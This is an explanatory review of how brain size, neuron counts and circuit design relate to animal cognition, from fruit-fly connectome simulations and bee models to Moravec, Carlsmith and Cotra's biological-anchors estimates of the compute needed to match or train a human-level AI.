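In these models, people decide which neurons connect to which, but wiring maps of the fruit fly let researchers copy the connections instead. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons of a fly's brain that uses simple rules. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and the strength of a connection depends only on how many synapses it has and whether they excite or inhibit. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It did similarly well for the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

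Feeding and grooming are close to reflexes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wiring could produce something more flexible. The researchers simulated 172,433 cells from a newer map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu's rules and no training. Of 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, seven behaved as expected. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. When the researchers connected the network to a simulated body, the simulated fly found 95% of the odor sources in a set of obstacle courses. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it found 18%.

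Most of the steering came from a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written, rather than from the wiring. The rule compares the odor on the fly's two sides and works out the turn. The network supplied one number, which set whether the fly should approach the odor and how strongly. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system and found that with the rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at +1, the fly found 23.5 of 32 sources using the real wiring, 22.9 using shuffled wiring, and 24.8 using a network without the mushroom body's main cells. Minnick and colleagues had seen a similar result in their own tests and say they did not show that the wiring computes the turn.

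The researchers also tried to teach the simulated fly to avoid an odor. After training that paired the odor with punishment, none of the 20 flies reached its source, though all had before. But flies punished without the odor avoided it just as much, so the training had taught them nothing specific to the odor. This was because 68% of the Kenyon cells responded to any odor, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and many fired with no odor at all. This is the failure in the last column of the table. The map does not record electrical connections between neurons, and the simulation treated one important inhibitory neuron as excitatory. When the researchers reduced one class of synapses to 15% of its strength, far fewer Kenyon cells fired, and only the flies that had smelled the odor during training learned to avoid it.

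Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male maps in simulated bodies to see what they could do without such help. Both networks extended the fly's mouthparts in response to sugar and resisted a push on a leg, and single legs could produce a stepping rhythm in a simplified version of the model. Neither network could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air. In the feeding circuit, each neuron's exact partners did not matter as long as the right cell types stayed connected, but shuffling the synapse counts nearly silenced the circuit.

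Training can make up for what the wiring lacks, but this makes it hard to tell what the wiring contributes. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the architecture of a controller that, according to Minnick and colleagues, learns by trial and error to move the body. But they also cite a project in which a worm's wiring map made a simulated fly walk, because a trained decoder translated the worm's signals for the fly's legs.

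### What a small model proves

A working model with four neurons proves that four neurons can do the task, given the right input, but not that bees do it that way. Models of number judgment now exist with one, four and nine neurons and with 530 units, and they work in different ways. Most reproduce the bees' choices reasonably well, so a good fit is weak evidence that any one of them is right. Predictions that could fail are more useful. Vasas and Chittka's circuit judges each card separately, so bees that use it should be unable to pick the middle one of three numbers. They should also count too few shapes if something delays them mid-scan.

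One task is also far short of a whole repertoire. A bee's 810,000 neurons would have room for about 157 skills if each needed its own copy of Cope's network, but the skills could share most of their neurons, since the matching rule adds only six to a circuit that the bee needs anyway. A shared circuit can store many memories. In *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network models*, Jesusanmi, Amin and colleagues (2024) used 20,000 simulated Kenyon cells and one output neuron to learn 400 views along a 27-meter route. On a shorter route, a robot steered by the network strayed from the right path by about 14 centimeters on average. But accuracy over the whole route was generally better when the network had trained on a smaller part of it, possibly because the memories were starting to interfere with one another.

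The main difficulty is probably explaining how a bee chooses which circuit to use, rather than finding room for the circuits. In these models, people made that choice. Vasas and Chittka's four-neuron model can pick the smaller number, pick the larger number or stop at the third landmark, but each task needs a different decision rule, which the researchers supplied. A bee in a new apparatus has to work out what the task is, where to look and what to ignore, with only sugar and quinine as feedback. Doing so is closer to what people mean by flexibility than counting is, and these models give almost no evidence about how many neurons it takes.

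The tasks may never have been good tests of sophistication. Cope and colleagues question whether learning an abstract concept has to be a higher cognitive process, and Vasas and Chittka see little value in ranking tasks by how hard they are for human-style reasoning. Ants, for example, seem to measure what fraction of a large shape lies to their left and to keep that fraction constant as they walk. Filippi, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Lateralised memory networks may explain the use of higher-order visual features*, reproduced this behavior with two simulated mushroom bodies that received raw pixels and measured no fractions. The simulated ant turned until the view was about equally familiar on both sides, which put its most common heading within about five degrees of that of real ants.

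If a few thousand neurons are enough for matching, a bee that passes the test is weaker evidence against the idea that neuron number sets intelligence. But a crow or a monkey that passes the same version doesn't support the idea either. If defenders of the idea call every task easy as soon as someone finds a small network that can do it, the idea becomes impossible to refute, so they would need to say in advance which tasks require many neurons. One candidate is a matching test with a long delay between the sample and the choice. Cope's network can match only while its Kenyon cells still respond less to the sample, whereas capuchin monkeys can learn the rule however long the delay is.

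## Whether circuit design matters more than size

In their review *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven asked what other animals do with billions of neurons if a few thousand can match colors or compare small numbers. They argued that larger brains contain many more copies of the same circuits. The copies sharpen the senses, add detail, and let an animal process more things at once and store more memories, but Chittka and Niven doubted that they lead to new kinds of behavior. In *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), a news release from his university, Chittka compares big brains to "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors". He and Niven suspected that a brain's division into specialized parts, and the connections between those parts, may matter more than size.

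One argument that circuit design matters more than size compares behavioral repertoires, the lists of distinct things that animals do. According to the summary in *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* (Collado, Montaner and colleagues, 2021), a large mammal's brain can be a million times the size of an insect's, but its repertoire is not much bigger. However, the length of such a list depends on who writes it. "Forages" can be one entry or thirty, and someone watching bees through the glass wall of a hive may divide behavior more finely than someone watching deer from a hillside. Counting entries also gives a reflex the same weight as a skill that takes years to learn.

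Comparing close relatives should reduce this problem. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* covers 79 species of octopuses, squid and their relatives, and found no sign that species with bigger brains have more ways of foraging or defending themselves. But many of the behavioral records were missing, so the analysis could easily have failed to detect a real relationship.

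Insects provide better evidence that animals can gain an ability without a visibly bigger brain. Some *Polistes* wasps recognize each other's faces, but their close relatives do not. Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012), in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, report that the visual regions of the brain are about the same size in both groups. The honeybee's dance draws on at least five senses, but anatomists who compared workers with queens, drones and the workers of species that do not dance found no pathways specific to it. Lihoreau and colleagues infer that small changes to existing circuits were enough, though nobody has identified the changes.

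Researchers have deliberately made such a change in mice. Logan and colleagues describe an experiment that gave mice the human version of FOXP2, a gene involved in language. The gene altered certain cells deep in the forebrain without noticeably changing the brain's size or shape, and the mice did better on some learning tasks.

However, size and design often change together. A survey of 22 species of wasps, bees and their relatives, which Lihoreau and colleagues also discuss, found that large mushroom bodies appeared about 90 million years before social life. They arose when wasps began to hunt other insects to feed their young, which probably required a better memory for places. But the mushroom bodies also gained new subdivisions and direct visual input at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of more neurons from that of better connections.

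### Why distant comparisons are noisy

Barron and Mourmourakis argue that correlations between neuron number and particular abilities weaken as researchers include more distantly related animals. This counts against the view that a neuron is worth about the same in every brain, because a wider range of brain sizes should make a real trend easier to see. They attribute the weakening to network structure, since an extra layer, an extra pathway and a new pattern of connections can each affect cognition differently, and a neuron count does not distinguish between them.

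Structure can set a limit that size does not remove. In a network whose signals only travel forward, for example, activity dies away soon after the input stops, no matter how many neurons there are. A single neuron that excites itself, like the memory neurons in Vasas and Chittka's counting model, can stay active for much longer. But bees, crows and people all have loops in their brains, so this example does not explain why their abilities differ. A structural explanation would have to identify a feature that one group has and another lacks, and show what it contributes.

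The statistical argument also depends on neuron counts that may be wrong. Barron and Mourmourakis reconstructed many of them by methods that Caspar and colleagues consider problematic, and errors in the counts would weaken a correlation. The effect could be largest in comparisons of distant groups, where the number of neurons per gram varies most, so some of the weakening may come from counting errors. These errors probably don't explain all of it, since ravens perform about as well as chimpanzees, which have about six times as many pallial neurons.

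Logan and colleagues question the measure of intelligence used in the correlation. They argue that researchers have favored measures on which humans score highest and ranked other species as steps leading up to humans. This approach assumes that behavior unambiguously reflects cognitive ability, that ability increases linearly with brain size, and that natural selection acts on both in the same way in every species. If an animal's abilities do not rise and fall together, its place on a single scale depends on which tests the researcher chose.

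Triki, van Schaik and Bshary report in *The Fish Challenge to Vertebrate Cognitive Evolution* that African cichlids with a relatively large cerebellum tended to do better when the experimenter reversed a rule. Those with a relatively large optic tectum, a visual region, tended to do worse on that task but better on the detour test. Averaging the two scores would hide both relationships. Even the guppies bred for larger brains do not fit a single scale very well. Logan and colleagues point out that almost all the links between their brain size and their performance depended on the sex of the fish or the details of the test.

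Primates fit a single scale better. In *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022) used a general score for ten groups of closely related primates, based on tasks such as reversing a rule and picking the odd one out. Groups with higher scores also judged quantities more precisely. A single scale may therefore be reasonable for comparing primates with each other but misleading for comparing a primate with a fish.

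### What extra neurons buy

Few experiments have given the same test to animals with very different brains. In 2020 Aurore Avarguès-Weber, József Fiser, Adrian Dyer and their colleagues did so with honeybees and people (Medical Xpress, *Similarities and dissimilarities between automatic learning in bees and humans*, 2020). Both saw the same scenes, made up of several abstract shapes, while they learned an easy, unrelated sorting task. Their choices between pairs of new scenes then showed whether they had picked up any patterns in the old ones without being trained to.

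*Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026) reports that bees applied what they had learned to new scenes as successfully as people did, but that bees and people had learned different things. Bees first learned how often each shape appeared and then which shapes appeared together, but showed no evidence of learning how well one shape predicted another. People became sensitive to the larger combinations of shapes first, and even eight-month-old infants detect predictive relationships.

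Suppose that in 100 scenes, a star appears 20 times, always with a cross to its right, and a circle appears 40 times, with a square to its right in 20 of them. A learner that only counts pairs would find the two pairs equally familiar, because each appears 20 times. But a learner that tracks how well one shape predicts another would notice that a star always has a cross to its right, while a circle has a square there only half the time.

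Fiser thinks that sensitivity to prediction may be crucial for learning anything highly complex. If so, bees and people differ in an important way in how they learn, despite their similar scores. This fits the view that architecture matters, but it is not strong evidence for it, because people have both different wiring and about 100,000 times as many neurons. The step bees are missing may also be small. They seem to learn both how often a pair appears and how often its first shape appears, and in the example, dividing the first number by the second gives the prediction. Testing fish, mice and crows in the same way would help to show whether the ability appears above a certain neuron count or only in certain groups of animals.

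Precision is easier to compare across species. Psychologists measure it with the Weber fraction, *w*, which is smaller in animals that can tell closer quantities apart. In the model that Bryer and colleagues used, an animal's impression of a number *n* varies from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. If those errors are independent, an animal choosing the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, is right with probability

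Φ(|a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An animal with a *w* of 0.2 would choose eight over four about 99% of the time, and one with a *w* of 0.5 would do so about 81% of the time.

Bees do much worse than this. Bryer and colleagues cite an experiment in which bees trained with sugar alone scored 54% on four versus eight, barely better than chance. Bees that also got a bitter penalty for mistakes scored 64%, which would correspond to a *w* of about 1.25. The penalty cannot have given them more neurons, so the 54% score must partly reflect something else, such as how carefully the bees looked. Bees may also judge quantities by a different mechanism, in which case *w* is not the right measure for them.

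Bryer and colleagues combined 49 studies of 672 birds and mammals from 33 species and corrected for shared ancestry. Species with more densely packed neurons in the cortex, or in its counterpart in birds, tended to be more precise. The density of neurons in the cerebellum also predicted precision, but the number of neurons there did not. Chittka and Niven expected repeated circuits to make perception more precise, among other benefits, though they did not have density in mind. The association with density may not extend to other abilities, since Sol and colleagues found that innovation in birds fell as density rose.

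The neuron data are thin, however. Bryer and colleagues had real counts for only 12 species. For the other primates, they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass:

cortical neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891

For those species, the count adds no information to the mass, so it cannot show whether neuron number predicts precision better than mass does. Densities were not calculated this way, so the density result covers fewer species.

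Memory capacity also seems to grow with brain size, but slowly. In one test that Triki and colleagues describe, an animal learns to choose the correct item from a pair, such as a red circle and a green square, then learns another pair and is tested on the earlier one. The best bees remembered four pairs. Trout, sticklebacks and iguanas remembered up to five, and chickens, mice and rats up to eight. An elephant remembered 22 before the researchers stopped the experiment. A mouse has at least 70 times as many neurons as a bee but remembered at most twice as many pairs.

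A bee's brain must have room for more than four pairs, since foragers remember routes and flowers, and a simulated network of 20,000 Kenyon cells learned 400 views. The test may measure how well an animal keeps similar memories from interfering with one another, rather than how many it can store. The test included only one elephant, so the biggest gap is the least certain.

More copies of a circuit can also save time. Suppose one circuit takes a fifth of a second to inspect an item. It needs two seconds to inspect ten items, while ten copies working in parallel need only a fifth of a second. The copies perform no new kind of computation, so Chittka and Niven would call this more of the same. But an animal whose prey leaves after one second needs the copies to inspect all ten items in time. Similarly, an animal that can keep only four things in mind can't do a task that requires five. Differences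 in quantity can therefore decide whether an animal can do something at all, so Chittka and Niven's distinction between more processing and new kinds of behavior is less sharp than it sounds.

Monkeys and people can process what they see in similar ways, though their brains differ greatly in size. In *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022) asked marmosets and people which of two objects appeared in a briefly flashed image. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and appeared against cluttered backgrounds. People were right 94% of the time after seeing each image for 50 milliseconds. Marmosets, whose brains weigh about eight grams, were right 80% of the time after seeing it for 250 milliseconds.

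The marmosets also tended to find the same images difficult as people did. Across 400 images, the correlation between marmosets' and people's results was 0.73, compared with 0.77 between macaques and people and 0.88 between one person and another. AlexNet, an artificial neural network, was about as accurate as the marmosets, but its correlation with people was only 0.52. So marmosets and people probably process these images in similar ways despite a nearly 200-fold difference in brain mass, though people are faster and more accurate.

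Kell and colleagues compared rats with marmosets, which are about the same size. Rats scored 71% and marmosets 93% on the same images, even though the rats' test was easier. The rats struggled most when an object appeared at a new angle or size. Primates have more visual areas in the cortex, which may explain the gap. But the animals were matched by body size, not neuron count, and rats have much blurrier vision, so the gap can't be attributed to circuit design alone.

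Extra neurons may also widen the range of things an animal can do, but evidence from fish complicates this idea. A typical fish has a brain about a tenth the size of a similarly heavy mammal's or bird's. Yet Triki and colleagues list fish that cooperate in hunting, infer rankings and respond to their reflections in the mirror test. Fish seem to perform some tasks less well than mammals and birds. When an object disappears behind one of two barriers, the fish species tested so far have found it 50% to 75% of the time, compared with up to 90% for primates, dolphins and birds.

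Triki and colleagues suspect that most of the tenfold difference in brain size has more to do with perception and movement than with thinking. Elephantfishes find prey by sensing electric fields. This ability requires so much brain tissue, mainly in a huge cerebellum, that their brains are about as large for their bodies as those of average birds and mammals. In birds, eye size and the shape of the beak and limbs predict relative brain size.

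The best reason to think that extra neurons do something useful is that brains use a lot of energy, about 20% of the body's total in an adult human. If additional copies of a circuit brought no benefit, natural selection would tend to remove them. But the benefit can be sharper vision or more dexterous hands, without any improvement in learning rules. Barrett and Godfrey note that because energy is limited, animals should devote it to the brain regions their way of life requires, so a bigger brain need not be better at everything.

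### Within groups and between them

The two sides may be less opposed than they seem. Neuron number could predict ability among animals that share a design but fail to predict it between groups with different designs. Suppose, in an invented example, that two groups of animals take the same learning test. In both groups, ten times as many neurons adds ten points, but group A's design is worth 20 points more than group B's:

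| Invented animal | Neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 million | 30 |
| A2 | 10 million | 40 |
| A3 | 100 million | 50 |
| B1 | 100 million | 30 |
| B2 | 1 billion | 40 |
| B3 | 10 billion | 50 |

Within each group, neuron number predicts the score perfectly. But A3 beats B1 by 20 points with the same number of neurons, and A1 matches B1 with a hundredth as many. A single line through all six animals rises by only four points for each tenfold increase in neurons and explains 40% of the variation. Combining the groups weakens the correlation, as Barron and Mourmourakis describe, even though the effect of neuron number within each group is unchanged.

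Mixing groups can also exaggerate the effect of neuron number. If group B had the better design, its scores would be 50, 60 and 70, and group A's would be 10, 20 and 30. The line would then rise by 16 points for each tenfold increase in neurons and explain 91% of the variation, but part of that rise would come from design. A strong correlation across distant groups therefore doesn't prove that neuron number determines ability.

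Evidence from real animals partly supports this picture. Collado and colleagues tested 120 wild bees from 16 species, giving each bee seven chances to learn whether a blue or a yellow strip held sugar. Species with heavier brains were more likely to choose the right color on the final test, and this held after a correction for shared ancestry. Brain weight relative to body size was a less certain predictor. Collado and colleagues excluded another 45 bees that ignored the strips or did not react. The excluded bees included carpenter bees, which are among the largest bees, so the relationship might have been weaker if a failure to respond had counted against them. The study also measured brain weight rather than neuron count.

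Other comparisons within a group do not fit this idea. Mice with more neurons did no better than other mice, and cephalopods with bigger brains did not have larger known repertoires. It is also unclear how similar two brains must be to count as sharing a design. If researchers may split a group whenever its members do not fall on one line, the idea can explain any result, so they would have to define the groups from anatomy before seeing the scores.

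The comparison between groups also rests on very few cases. Fessl's *Reptiles Are the Real Bird Brains* describes a study that found just four significant jumps in neuron number in more than 300 million years of reptile, bird and mammal evolution. Adding hundreds of bird species would make the line for birds more precise but would still leave only a handful of independent jumps. Each jump also came with other changes. Marhounová and colleagues mention differences in neuron types and signaling molecules, which neuron counts don't measure.

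A good test would start with real neuron counts, by brain region, for many species in several groups. These are especially scarce for insects, because the soup method has only recently been applied to them. Researchers would then give all the species the same tasks, adapted to their senses and motivation, and record how quickly each one learns as well as its final score. For each task, they could fit

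score = group offset + slope × log₁₀(neurons)

and compare the two terms. If neuron number is what matters, the offsets should be close to zero, and a bird and a monkey with the same number of pallial neurons should learn at about the same rate. If design matters more, the offsets should be large compared with the slope. In the invented example, the offset is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in neurons.

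Experiments could then change circuit design or neuron number while holding the other constant. The mice with the human version of FOXP2 come close to a change in design alone. Nobody has yet changed neuron number alone, since even the guppies bred for larger brains gained more than neurons. A direct test of Chittka and Niven's claim would add neurons to a particular circuit without changing its pattern of connections, then measure speed, memory and transfer to new problems separately.

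## How forecasts turn brain size into a compute requirement

Forecasters were estimating the brain's computing power long before anyone had a quick way to count neurons. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many switching operations a human brain performs, compared them with the switching in computer circuits, and got about a trillion operations per second. AI researchers were then using computers that performed about a million, so his estimate struck people as horribly pessimistic, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later raised it to about 100 trillion.

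### Moravec's chart

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he knew roughly what it computes. About a million fibers leave it, and each one reports edges or motion in its own patch of the image about ten times per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so a computer that does the retina's job needs

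1 million detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He then placed animals and machines on one chart, rating each by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behavior. The method works for any animal, since it needs only the amount of brain tissue. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay that uses the same method, puts a gram of rat brain at about 50,000 MIPS, so a mouse brain of about 0.4 grams comes to 20,000 MIPS. The essay also says that personal computers had caught up with insects by 1999, though it calls the extrapolation "risky".

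The chart's estimates depend on measuring brains by size rather than by neuron count. A honeybee's brain, at one cubic millimeter, is 1.5 million times smaller than a human's, which gives it about 67 MIPS. But humans have only about 106,000 times as many neurons as honeybees, so scaling by neuron count gives the bee about 940 MIPS, 14 times as much. If computing power depends on neuron count rather than size, the chart underrates insects.

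Moravec's one check on his figure was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the power of a 3 million MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a person. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Moravec argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too, so the check would hardly have exposed an estimate ten times too low.

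### Counting signals instead

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. His main one follows the signals that neurons send each other:

brain FLOP/s = synapses × signals per second × FLOP per signal + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

The first term covers signals crossing synapses, and the second covers each neuron working out whether to fire. Most of the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or more:

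| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| **First term** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1 million |
| **Second term** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

Adding the two terms doubles each end of the range, which hardly matters on this scale, so the brain compute estimate runs from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the low end, a signal counts as one multiplication or addition and a neuron as a very simple unit. The high end allows for modeling more of the synapse's chemistry and simulating the neuron's changing voltage in detail.

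Better neuron counts would barely narrow this range, because the plausible averages for humans, 61 to 99 billion, differ by less than a factor of two, while the range covers a factor of 10,000. The largest source of uncertainty in the first term is FLOP per signal, which depends on how much of a synapse's activity affects behavior. The formula also treats every neuron alike, so an elephant's huge cerebellum would give it three times the human figure in the second term.

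The other methods don't count signals. One updates Moravec's approach by scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. Another is based on how much information the brain can move around. A third uses physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This ceiling is 70,000 times the top of the other range, so it rules out very little.

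In a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough computing power to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

### From running a brain to training one

By this estimate, the hardware already exists. Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that a supercomputer in Japan could do 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure, and asked why the world did not already have human-level AI. One answer is that training such a system takes far more computation than running it.

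Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate that larger amount. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first set the model's size, starting with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplying by ten, mainly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

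She also compared existing AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as sophisticated. Alexander found this baffling and asked "Impressive at what?", since bees and AlphaStar perform different tasks.

Cotra then estimated the number of parameters. In typical networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 FLOP per input, and she expected a model working at human speed to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs per second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain.

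Larger models need more training data. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second (the time a person would take to handle the same data), P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. From experiments with existing models, she estimated that K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the horizon, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

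She worked through a small example, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, because she had solid evidence that mice learn complex behaviors but considered the evidence for smaller animals more ambiguous. With 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and three billion parameters, the formula gives

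10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

Model size enters the formula twice, because a bigger model takes more compute to run and also needs more examples. A tenfold increase in the brain compute estimate therefore raises the training requirement about 63-fold, and Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude widens to about seven.

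Second, the horizon could range from seconds to years. A model learning to handle customer service calls may need only a few seconds or minutes of work before its performance can be measured, while one learning to run a company might need years. Cotra took seriously the possibility that quick, flexible learning requires a long horizon, since natural selection acted on animals' ability to learn over whole generations. But people might find ways to reward good decisions early, or a model might learn most of what it needs from short tasks and only the rest from long ones.

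She illustrated the last idea with a mixture of horizons from one second to 32 years. If the shortest tasks make up 80% of the training data, the next shortest make up 80% of the remainder, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. With a share of 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years.

### Six anchors

Cotra did not choose one answer. She used six biological anchors and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to give the right amount of computation. Three of them apply her formula to a brain-sized model with different horizons. These are her medians for training with 2020 algorithms:

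| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
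| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles all animal evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra put a probability distribution on every input, so multiplying the central values does not give the medians for the neural network anchors.

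The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and it was still much less useful than a person for nearly every job that involves language. Babies may also inherit useful expectations about faces, language and physics. Cotra then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could easily afford, because if so little were enough, one of them would probably have built transformative AI already. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

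The evolution anchor multiplies three rough guesses:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, which has about 7,500 synapses and so might perform about 10,000 FLOP/s. This choice makes some sense because nematodes are so numerous that together they would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP every second, slightly more than all living humans. Cotra thought engineers could probably do better than evolution, which never had to limit how much computation it used. Some later accounts give this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists a rival estimate by Ege Erdil with the same value.

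The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched only through compact genomes that build brains, not through all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Cotra used mice to argue against taking this too literally. The mouse genome is about as long as ours, so if genome size determined the cost of training, the video game learner would have cost only a few million dollars. Researchers had tried to build such systems, without much success.

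### When someone can afford it

For the other half of the forecast, Cotra used three trends to estimate how much computation a developer could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed roughly every two to three years, though she had spent the least time on this trend. She capped all three trends.

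Cotra then worked out, for each year, the probability that the affordable amount of compute would exceed the required amount. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarizes the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

The weights on the anchors mattered less than one might expect. Alexander changed them in 2022, dropping the genome anchor and giving the lifetime anchor 20%. He also cut the limit on spending by a factor of ten, slowed hardware progress and sped up algorithmic progress. Some of these changes offset one another, and the median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

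Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, used the biological anchors report to decide which probabilities were hard to defend. He never thought the method could pick out a year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, including that nobody will build transformative AI in a single enormous run of trial and error. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and said he would have little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50% by 2036.

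### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can score the forecast date yet, since AI had not transformed the world on that scale by December 2026, but the trends behind it can be checked. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022. In February 2026, Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data and projections.

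The key quantity is effective compute, the computation available for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure is 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the gap comes from algorithms, which made training about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the forecasters had left out.

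Alexander considers Cotra's spending forecast close to what happened. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this with a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier contests) expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

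Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper, which found that by 2019 researchers could match a 2012 image classifier with 44 times less computation. The computation required had therefore halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Alexander argues that she should have assumed a faster one, because easy tasks leave less room for improvement than the hardest ones.

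Language models did improve faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. But their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, so the rate is very uncertain.

Small differences in annual growth add up. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's anchors is around 10³⁵, twelve orders of magnitude higher. The time to cover that distance is

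years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth)

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

The first row multiplies Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, when she expected growth in spending to slow. The match with her median is partly a coincidence, because her full model also includes a burst of spending before 2025 and limits on later progress. But the calculation helps explain why her date is later than steady growth of 3.6 times a year would suggest. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the date was 2030.

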